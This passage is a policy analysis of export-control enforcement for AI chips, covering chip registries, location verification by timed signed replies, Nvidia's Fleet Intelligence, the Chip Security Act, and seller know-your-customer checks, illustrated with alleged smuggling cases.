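| Direct sale, two plants | 3 | 86% | 97% |
| Distributor and two resellers, one plant | 5 | 77% | 95% |
| Distributor and two resellers, two plants | 6 | 74% | 94% |

Removing the three dealers would raise the share of unbroken records from 74% to 86%, while merging the two plants on the longest route would raise it to 77%. The calculation does not include the number of countries.

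A registry could also ask the buyer and the seller to report each transfer separately. If each independently forgets 5% of the time, both forget 0.25% of the time, and about 98.5% of chips would have an unbroken record after six transfers. This would prevent most gaps caused by forgetting, but not those caused by a buyer and seller agreeing to hide a sale.

Belfield recommends making a chip's last recorded holder responsible if someone diverts it. A reseller that doesn't report a sale would remain liable for a chip it no longer has, which is a good reason to report it. If the rule raised reporting from 95% to 99% of transfers, the share of chips with unbroken records after six transfers would rise from 74% to 94%.

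A dealer can end its liability by truthfully reporting a sale to a shell company with no assets to seize. The last holder would often be such a company. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects smugglers to replace shell companies easily once officials shut them down. One possible remedy is for the seller to share the liability until someone has confirmed that the buyer's site is real. Distributors would then check their customers more carefully, but they might also refuse to deal with small, honest ones.

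A complete registry can also be wrong about where chips are. In one of IAPS's scenarios, smugglers set up a real but small cloud company, which buys 8,000 GPUs a year directly from Nvidia or a server builder and sends 80% of them to China. Every sale before the GPUs go to China is genuine and the sellers report them all, so the registry would have no gaps, but 6,400 GPUs would be in the wrong country. IAPS's numbers are guesses, but the alleged Super Micro scheme was similar. A registry would have listed Company-1 as the holder of its servers, which was correct on the day of delivery.

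Even so, a registry could have made that kind of scheme harder. A seller normally sees only its own sales, while a registry would show a buyer's combined orders from Super Micro, Dell and Asus. Officials could compare the total with the space and power at the declared site, and would notice if two companies had declared the same room. A registry would also speed up investigations. Anyone who could read the number of a GPU found in Shanghai could immediately look up its last declared holder, instead of asking each company on the route for its invoices.

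### The balance at one plant

A registry doesn't have to rely entirely on reports of sales. An auditor can also check a single plant by adding its opening stock to its receipts, then subtracting its shipments and its closing count. Suppose a server plant starts the period with 400 AI chips, receives 2,000, ships 1,850 and counts 470 at the end:

400 + 2,000 − 1,850 − 470 = 80

The plant can't account for 80 chips. At the $31,000 per chip implied by the Super Micro case, they would be worth about $2.5 million.

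Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for." Ansari compares chip registries to this system. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they come in whole, individually numbered units. A nuclear plant handles powders and liquids, which its staff can't measure perfectly and which leave residue in pipes, so a small discrepancy is normal. The balance for chips should be exactly zero, and if it isn't, the chip plant should be able to list the missing 80. However, chips give off no radiation that a detector at the gate could pick up. Factories also make millions of them a year for ordinary commercial use, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge.

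The 80 chips may not have been diverted. Perhaps 45 were on faulty boards that the plant sent back to its supplier and logged as returns instead of shipments. Another 20 might be on a repair bench that was missed in the stock count, and the plant might have scrapped 10 without reporting it, which would leave five unexplained.

Recording mistakes can also hide a loss. If a customer returned a server with eight GPUs and nobody logged its arrival, the closing count would include those eight chips but the receipts would not. They would offset eight missing chips, so a calculated shortfall of five would really be 13.

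Replacement boards cause a different problem. When a supplier exchanges a faulty board for a working one, the number of chips stays the same but their serial numbers change. A registry that tracks individual chips would show one missing chip and one unexpected chip, although nothing is wrong. Counting chips without identifying them would avoid this false alarm, but it would not detect the theft of a new GPU if the thief left a broken one in its place.

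Data centers would produce many more of these mismatches than server plants. CNAS estimated that about 5% of Nvidia's A100s fail each year in heavy use, though it had to infer this from a specification sheet. It also found a rate of about 28% for GPUs in Titan, an older supercomputer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is equivalent to about 17% of the GPUs a year, although some of the failures presumably didn't require a new GPU.

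Even at an annual replacement rate of 5%, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would replace 5,000 a year. If its staff forgot to report one replacement in 20, this one honest owner would add 250 mismatches a year to the registry. A single form that paired the old chip's number with the new chip's would prevent many of them, provided the supplier also reported receiving the old chip.

### The accounting duty already in force

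The closest existing rule is the accounting paragraph in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, which lets chips move between factories without individual licenses. Companies that use the exception must be able to account for the number of controlled items that enter and leave each facility, and should update these records at least every six months.

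This covers receipts and shipments, two of the four terms in the plant's balance, but the paragraph doesn't mention a physical count. In the example above, the plant's records would show 2,000 chips in and 1,850 out, which is consistent with a stock of 550. Only someone who counted the chips in the warehouse would find that there were 470.

The paragraph also requires the number of items but not their identities, so the records wouldn't reveal a swap. Companies keep these records and the paragraph doesn't require them to file anything with BIS, so nobody routinely compares one plant's records of what it shipped with the next plant's records of what it received. Six months is also a long interval, given that the largest batch in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China in about three weeks.

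The duty also covers warehouses that store chips under the exception, including those of some distributors, but it ends before delivery to the final user and doesn't cover later resales. BIS could turn it into a decent registry for factories by adding chip numbers, a regular stock count and a central file. The extra cost would probably be modest because the companies already need a system for counting what goes in and out. But this would mostly improve factory records, and none of the documented cases involves a leak from a factory.

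### Objections to a registry

A company's chip orders reveal much about its plans. Sastry and colleagues include leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through computing power, and a central chip database would be an obvious target for spies. The agency running it could reduce the damage by storing each country's records separately and answering only narrow questions. For example, a customs officer might ask whether a chip belongs to the company exporting it and get only a yes or no, though a spy inside the agency could still see more.

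Privacy is a smaller concern for cloud companies than for individuals and small laboratories. Sastry and colleagues ask whether a registry could exempt small owners. They also point out that governments already record many private transactions, such as the cash payments above $10,000 that American businesses must report. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from its proposed inspections, as long as that part of the market remains small.

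An exemption like that would be risky in a registry. IAPS guesses that a typical shell company might buy 100 GPUs a year from a distributor, which it could split into 13 exempt orders. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to a buyer's total purchases over a year. Even then, a smuggler could buy 100 chips through 13 companies and keep each one below the limit.

A foreign reseller may feel that an American registry shouldn't apply to it, and its government may agree. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, opposed a bill to track the location of advanced chips because it wasn't yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. Hoefer added that the bill came just as the United States was negotiating over AI with individual countries.

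Suppliers may have more influence over compliance than governments do. A distributor can refuse to sell to anyone who won't report, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest restricting firmware updates and vendor support for owners who don't comply. Such pressure, like a threat to cut off chip supplies, would work better on established companies than on short-lived resellers. Other countries might accept a registry run by an allied or international body more readily than one run by BIS, but governments would need time to agree on who should run it.

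Honest second-hand dealers would also have to file reports on goods that lose value quickly, and some might sell off the record to avoid the trouble. In return, dealers could probably charge more for used chips that buyers can confirm aren't stolen. But that confirmation wouldn't matter to someone in China who is already paying extra for a smuggled GPU.

The largest gap in a new registry is the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose taking an inventory at a starting date, based on owners' reports and physical inspections, and monitoring the chips from then on. Large cloud companies could do this, but anyone with smuggled chips would not report them. Rahman warns that developers can now combine old, unregistered chips with newer ones in the same training run.

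The gap should shrink fairly quickly, though. If total computing power grew at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports for quarterly chip sales, it would be 6.25 times larger after two years, and the chips sold before the registry began would provide only about 16% of it.

### Which kind of dispersal matters for a registry

Dispersed assembly does little to weaken a chip registry. Each new plant adds one more balance to check, but the manufacturer that owns it already tracks its parts and depends on future chip deliveries. A new plant adds a transfer if a separate company runs it, but may not if an existing company does. A registry could handle dozens more plants if their owners all reported in the same format.

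Dispersed distribution is a much more serious problem, because dealers add transfers and are likely to report them less reliably. On the route with six transfers, three manufacturers and three dealers are each responsible for reporting one. If the manufacturers report 99% of their transfers and the dealers 90%, about 71% of chips would have an unbroken record. Perfect reporting by the manufacturers would raise this to only 73%, while perfect reporting by the dealers would raise it to 97%.

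Better reporting would not solve the problem of false buyers, who can appear after a single direct sale as well as at the end of a long chain of dealers. Rahman rates a chip registry combined with location verification as highly effective against evaders without state backing and moderately effective against states. Without location verification, a registry contains only what the last holder declared.

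## Location verification

A location check relies on information from the chip instead of the last holder's declaration. In the most studied version, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Network researchers have used the same principle to locate ordinary computers since at least 2004. The harder problems are getting a fast enough reply from a chip whose holder is honest and deciding what to do about chips that don't reply.

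### How a timed reply limits distance

Recent AI chips each contain a secret key, a long number that stays inside the chip. The manufacturer holds a matching public key, which can check the chip's digital signatures but can't create them. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends the result back. The landmark stops the clock, then uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this challenge. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply in one country and play it back from another.

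The clock measures the trip out and back, so the chip's distance from the landmark has an upper limit:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 100 km to the limit.

Suppose a chip in Johor, Malaysia, replies to a landmark in Singapore within 8 milliseconds. If signals travel 200 km per millisecond, as they do in fiber, the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 km from the landmark. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Signals move faster through air, and *AI Compute Governance*, a 2024 forum post, suggests assuming 300 km per millisecond unless the whole path is known to be fiber. That raises the limit to 1,200 km, which still excludes China.

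The formula gives only a maximum distance, because busy routers, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add to the delay. If the chip in Johor took 30 milliseconds to reply, the test would show only that it was within 3,000 km of the landmark. That area includes southern China, but the slow reply would not be evidence that the chip was there. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

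An 800 km circle around Singapore also covers all of Peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and a little of southern Thailand, so a chip that passes the test could be in any of four countries. The test can rule out smuggling to China, but it would not detect an unlicensed resale from Malaysia to Indonesia.

### Why northern Thailand needs a closer landmark

Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal's round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds. A reply in that time shows only that the chips are within 2,000 km of Singapore, and a circle of that radius just reaches Hainan, in China. A data center in Chiang Mai therefore could not use a landmark in Singapore to prove that its chips were outside China.

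| Landmark | Fastest possible reply from Chiang Mai | Slowest reply that still excludes China | Time left for ordinary network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 20 ms | 20 ms | None |
| Bangkok | 5.8 ms | 8.3 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Chiang Mai | Under 0.1 ms | 3.3 ms | About 3.2 ms |

The figures are rounded and assume a straight-line path at the speed of light in fiber. The Chiang Mai landmark has a larger advantage than the last column shows, because a message that crosses one city passes through fewer routers than one that crosses half the country.

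Ordinary delays can easily use up a margin of a few milliseconds. In *AI Compute Governance*, a public speed test of Microsoft's cloud from British Columbia implied a distance that stretched across the Pacific. The calculation doubled the distance by using the full round-trip time instead of half, but even the corrected figure would presumably be too imprecise for a site near a border.

Location is harder to verify at some sites than in Chiang Mai. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China. A data center's distance from the Chinese border therefore matters more than the number of countries that have data centers.

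According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Estimates by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, range from 39 to 500. Thirty-nine landmarks might cover the main data center hubs but would probably leave many sites like Chiang Mai without one nearby.

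### Tests on real chips

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the technology, which relies on the chip's ability to prove its identity, already has commercial uses. Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary and report no accuracy or error rate for it. The demonstration is good evidence that an existing chip can sign a challenge and reply, but it does not show how often a chip in a busy data center would fail the test despite being where its owner says it is.

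*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud GPU. The test timed messages between the GPU and public measurement points with published coordinates, drew a circle around each point to mark the farthest away the GPU could be, and looked for the area where all the circles overlapped. Of the 169 points that responded, one was registered at a location much too far away for it to have exchanged messages with the GPU in less than a millisecond, as it had. The registered location was wrong, and the method discarded the point because it was inconsistent with the others.

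The 0.6% error rate applies to the landmarks, not to the chip. A landmark recorded in the wrong place could clear a smuggled chip or cast suspicion on a legitimate one. An official network could avoid most such errors by surveying its own servers, whereas the recorded locations of public measurement points depend on what their operators report.

A correct distance measurement also doesn't locate the chip if another device can impersonate it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract a chip's secret key. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype recognized up to 100% of GPUs in tests. Those tests were too small to establish whether the method would work on a national scale, where even 99.9% accuracy would mean misidentifying 100 out of every 100,000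 GPUs.

A system that checked 1 million chips a day would also produce about 1,000 false alarms daily if chips in their reported locations failed the check 0.1% of the time. Waiting for three failures in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the failures were independent. But one damaged cable could make every chip in a data center fail the check for days, so investigators would need to look at failures by site as well as by chip.

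### Plants, dealers and chips in boxes

Dispersed assembly makes little difference to this method because the chip's identity is a key inside the chip. The chip's designer can record the key's public half before the chip reaches any server plant, so a plant in Mexico or Malaysia doesn't have to create an identity or vouch for one. If a repair shop later moves the GPU to another server, the key moves with it.

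Plants do affect firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to add location checks through a firmware update, and AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel firmware engineer, Petrie, who doubts that adding them would take much work. But server builders would have to include the new version, and a server that spent six months in a warehouse could arrive with an old one, which the owner would then have to update. With more plants and warehouses, more old versions would be in circulation, although a manufacturer could limit this by withholding other updates or support until the owner installed the right version.

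Dealers are much less of a problem for location checks than for a registry. An unreported sale can leave a gap in a chip's records, but the chip can still reply to a landmark. The verifier still needs a registry entry or similar record to know where the chip should be. If a dealer legitimately sold a server from Malaysia to a buyer in the Philippines and nobody reported the sale, its chips would appear to have been diverted.

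CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making one organization responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several sales. That organization could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. This would keep responsibility from passing to a small reseller that may soon close, but the organization would still need someone to report each sale.

The larger gap is that an unpowered chip can't respond to a location check, so the method doesn't work between the factory and the data center. Avellar and Grunewald note that it would not detect diversion in transit. It can show where a chip ends up, but not which warehouses and dealers handled it along the way.

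Suppose a rule had required each server in the Super Micro case to reply within 30 days of delivery to Company-1. The $510 million batch allegedly left for China in about three weeks, so it would have been gone before the first deadline. The servers could then have trained models in China without ever contacting a landmark. The likely warning would have been missing replies from servers expected in Southeast Asia, with no signal showing that they were in China.

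Even so, a missing response after 30 days would have been a much earlier warning than the indictment, which came ten months after the shipments. The dummy servers that allegedly fooled two sets of inspectors would also have failed verification, because a replica with a convincing label has no secret key to sign with.

Chips may fail to respond to location checks for legitimate reasons, such as being in storage, under repair or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If 3% of 1 million chips did not respond for such reasons, investigators would have 30,000 to explain. They could start with buyers that had many unresponsive chips and no record of earlier equipment problems, and follow up with visits.

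### Satellites, cellular networks and physical trackers

CSET compared physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. That is a strong result for the range of assumptions CSET chose, but CSET still warns that timed replies have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

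Satellite positioning can locate a phone to within a few meters, but a data center GPU has no satellite receiver, and satellite signals are weak indoors. CSET judged satellite methods insufficiently secure, along with methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

A newer proposal uses mobile networks. In November 2026, engineers at Texas A&M University proposed putting a 5G radio, a cryptographic processor and a lock in the same package as the GPU. Their paper, *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), starts from a weakness of internet checks. Each reply passes through the owner's operating system, network card and internet connection, which all vary in speed, so the verifier has to accept some slow replies from chips that are where their owners say they are. An owner could use that allowance to hide a chip's real distance.

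The allowance, in kilometers, is half the signal speed times the difference in response time between the slowest acceptable reply and the fastest honest one. In simulations of ordinary 5G, the difference was 39.28 milliseconds, which could hide a distance of about 3,900 km. A low-latency version of 5G cut it to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km. When the simulated signal took a detour, the low-latency system rejected every reply once the detour reached 300 km, while the ordinary system did so only at 2,000 km.

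The lock would let the GPU work only while it held a lease, a short-lived permission renewed by passing each check. An earlier design, PowerCATS, times signals over power lines and permanently locks any chip that fails a check. Rajaraman and colleagues found that a permanent lock would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks on their own system, because each check rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. With leases, no honest chip stopped for more than one check.

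These results all come from simulations with a single chip and no other traffic on each mobile cell. The simulated chip also had a clear line of sight to a base station 300 meters away, which seems optimistic for a GPU in a metal case inside a building. Rajaraman and colleagues leave busy cells and blocked signals for later work.

Each approved site under the 5G system would need its own private 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier instead of the chip's owner, whereas one internet landmark can serve many data centers. Each new country would require new carriers, radio licenses and equipment. Because the radio has to be part of the chip package, the system couldn't cover the millions of GPUs already in use.

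A physical tracker can follow goods while the chips are switched off, so it can reveal warehouses and transit countries that a timed reply misses. American authorities hid trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, some in the packaging and some inside the servers, according to a Reuters investigation described in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Trackers suit investigations of particular suspects better than routine checks on every sale. A tracker in the packaging is also lost if someone repacks the server, as Company-1's logistics firm allegedly did.

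Another physical method is to have owners send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip in China would be hard to deliver in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, while CSET found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. The disagreement may depend on how well embassy staff, most of whom would be new to this work, could recognize a substitute chip.

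Avellar and Grunewald argue that returning chips would disrupt data centers very little. A study they cite found that a supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs each year, so its staff already had a routine for removing them. Estimates of GPU failure rates at other sites are much higher, which suggests that returns would add even less to the existing work there.

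### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The program lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centers and could indicate which country the GPUs are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the software times messages to Nvidia's servers and uses the GPU's security features to confirm its identity. Avellar and Grunewald report that the location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

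At first, customers could choose whether to install the software. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an owner who controls such software can turn it off or remove it. An honest cloud company might install it to manage its equipment, but a smuggler would have no reason to.

Nvidia changed its policy on November 30, 2026, and will now require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. When the software was new, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, but it now presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to help combat diversion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

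This is by far the largest known use of the method, but it covers only a small share of the millions of AI chips sold each year. Nvidia can now measure how often sites that report their location truthfully still fail the check. That failure rate would be more useful to regulators than another demonstration on a few H100s.

The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, whose missing chips make up a large part of the known allegations. It would not cover American front companies such as Janford, or foreign businesses that buy servers for their own use rather than to rent out. Nvidia can threaten to stop supplying a neocloud that removes the software, but like other supply threats, this would do little to deter a company that intended to place only one order.

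Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, since it would be looking for violations among its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports. The allegations against an Nvidia manager in the Keelung case give this recommendation some support.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's policy is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Republican US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the original version covered goods in two export control categories, 3A090 and 4A090. These are roughly the most powerful chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters would also have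 to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

The latest detailed text of the Chip Security Act is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provision in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on any covered product exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the product has gone to a "destination of concern," using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill becomes law.

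That last condition seems to favor firmware. A 5G radio that nobody has built would not be feasible on that date. Nobody can add hardware to a used GPU that a Malaysian dealer reexports two years later, but its owner could install a firmware update.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among facility inspections, company statements, and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under the strictest option, a GPU would signal its location when it came online, but the bill does not require timed replies.

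This choice would largely decide whether the law worked. A rule that accepted a company's own statement would not have stopped Company-1, which allegedly supplied false leases. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, similarly argues that if a buyer knows when the text's "periodic" inspections will happen, it can move or replace the evidence. A required reply from each chip would be harder to fake, though it would still miss chips in transit.

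Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which are longer than in the 2025 version. If the bill became law in December 2026, the department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers took about 280,000 chips to China in 2025, so they could take a similar number during the year-long wait. The department could act sooner, however.

By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's version of the defense bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. In November, negotiators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill, and Rehman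 expected the final text in December.

The bill's supporters include conservatives who want stricter controls on China. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States has no idea where its most important chips go and that the bill is a practical remedy. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, has been working with Nvidia on the technical questions.

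The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says the company's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about the conversation. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that it considers some tracking feasible.

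### Objections and replies

The most serious technical objection is that a location feature could make chips less secure. A chip proves its identity using a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps keys and confidential data away from the rest of the computer. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that giving this area a new path to the network would undermine its purpose. Attackers could also target the landmark servers by flooding them with traffic or interfering with their timing.

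CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. Software would be the cheapest and least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but couldn't help with chips already sold, so CSET recommended firmware. The R Street Institute calls this the least bad choice, and adds that some chips under export controls don't have a secure enclave.

The objection is partly right. A firmware bug can affect every chip that runs the firmware, and the enclave is a bad place for a mistake. But the chip doesn't need its own internet connection. The server can receive the challenge and pass it to the GPU, which would sign it much as it already signs proofs of identity. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the contact between the new function and the rest of the chip. Outside testing before release would still be worth the delay, because a flaw could expose the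 data of every honest customer, while the benefit is catching a much smaller number of smugglers.

Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost less than $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a network monitoring 1 million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while a chip's price is around $31,000. These figures exclude the staff who would investigate alarms, and CSET describes the overall cost as feasible but "non-trivial." Countries with only a few data centers would need additional landmarks, which would raise the cost per chip there, but probably not by enough to make cost a decisive objection.

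Some critics compare the feature to spyware. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not detect what models or data its owner was working on. Companies such as Nvidia already collect more revealing information, including power use and temperature. This is a good answer to concerns about how much data is collected, but a weaker one to concerns about who receives it. A cloud company might share its chips' temperatures with a supplier and still object to sending the chips' locations to the American government.

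Fleet Intelligence has weakened Hoefer's claim that location tracking isn't viable. But Hoefer also argues in Tech Policy Press that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving a remote customer with ties to China. That is correct, but a seller or cloud provider can check its customers as well as the chip's location.

Foreign customers may also worry that the United States could do more than locate their chips. In 2025, China accused Nvidia of building location tracking and remote shutdown into its products. A reader of Schneier's (2025) blog post on the story, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, asked how remote shutdown could work on a GPU that doesn't handle its own networking. Nvidia's chief security officer denied that its chips had back doors and wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted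 in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*).

It's reasonable to suspect that a location check might lead to further controls, even though a publicly announced check isn't secret and can't stop a chip from working. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* discusses whether regulators could one day remotely lock chips found in restricted places, and the 5G design includes a lock from the start. A buyer might accept a location check and later find that a firmware update did more than check location.

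Chinese distrust matters little where the chips aren't supposed to be in China anyway. It matters more for lawful sales such as the H200, and for buyers in Southeast Asia who could choose Chinese chips instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could reliably check where chips were, it would have less reason to extend export controls to third countries. Since November, companies in Malaysia and Thailand have had a practical reason to want location checks in exchange for fewer controls. BIS could offer easier licenses to companies whose chips respond regularly to these checks, and outside experts could review the firmware to confirm it contains no lock.

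## Know-your-customer checks by chip sellers and cloud providers

Finding out who is using a chip over the internet requires checking the customer, because a location check can't show this. A chip seller can check a buyer before handing over the hardware, but has little control afterward. A cloud provider keeps the hardware and rents out its use, so it can monitor customers for as long as they pay and can cut off their access. American export rules have long given sellers reasons to check their buyers. Since November 2026, they have also required checks by data centers that might rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

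### What a chip seller has to know

Many of the American prohibitions depend on what the seller knew about the user, the use or the destination. The seller doesn't have to guarantee where a chip ends up. BIS defines knowledge broadly in guidance that Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a June letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be going to the wrong user or place, and a seller that sees one has to ask about it. If the seller can't explain the red flag and ships anyway, it runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'" of a violation.

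A seller also cannot protect itself by avoiding signs of a problem. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods. BIS calls this self-blinding and can treat it as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty. BIS added more red flags to the guidance in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. But a seller that sees nothing abnormal has much less reason to investigate, so a smuggler can avoid scrutiny mainly by looking like an ordinary customer.

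The simplest check is an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where. Sellers also collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and Avellar and Grunewald report that most checks go no further. For high-risk cases, they propose adding a search for parent companies, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own a company). The seller would compare all these names with the Entity List and the American lists of sanctioned and military users. Commercial services can automate the ownership search, but they only find owners who appear in their data.

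A line-of-business check compares an order with the customer's business. The alleged front in the Tampa case, which Fortune (2026) describes as a fake realty company, should have failed this check. A more careful smuggler would set up or buy a company that plausibly needs GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of this check as low and that of enhanced customer checks as medium.

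### When a distributor sells to a reseller

All of these checks work best when the seller deals with the user.

| Check | Seller deals directly with the user | Distributor sells to a reseller, which sells to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Red flags | The seller sees the user's order, emails and payment | The distributor sees the reseller's order, which may combine several users |
| End-user certificate | The seller can question the person who signed it | The distributor gets a paper from a company it has never dealt with |
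| Ownership search | Covers the user | Covers the reseller, and the user only if the reseller names it truthfully |
| Line of business | The seller can compare the order with the user's business | A large order looks normal, because the reseller's business is selling servers |

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders aren't legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells their chips, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them. The reseller is liable for its own sales. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without its government's agreement, though collecting the money may be harder.

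In theory, a longer chain could mean more checks. If three sellers each had an independent 30% chance of catching a false buyer, together they would have about a 66% chance. But the checks are independent only if each seller investigates the user itself. If the distributor and manufacturer rely on the reseller's certificate, the chance stays at 30%, or falls to zero if the smuggler owns the reseller.

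After the Commerce Department asked how Nvidia's chips were reaching China, the company asked Dell and Super Micro to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had avoided detection so far. Their accounts show that smugglers could get past the checks, but not how often, since reporters were less likely to meet those who had been caught.

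Customer checks are easier for the foundries that make chips than for the companies that sell them. There are few foundries, and a chip designer has to work with one for a long time, so a front company posing as a designer would have to fake much more than one posing as a reseller. BIS requires foundries to file quarterly reports on certain designers that use them.

### Two orders from Thailand

The best-documented example of a seller's questions stopping a sale is the case against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that they used the names of companies in Thailand to order servers for buyers in China. Officers arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered days later. No court has yet tested these claims.

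In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

The plan began to fail that month, when English asked the server company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February, the chip manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. The server company then put the order on hold and refunded the payment, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The article identifies the server company as probably Super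 Micro and the chip manufacturer as probably Nvidia. It also describes a purchase order for 232 servers worth $61.8 million, which may have been part of the original order or a smaller version of it.

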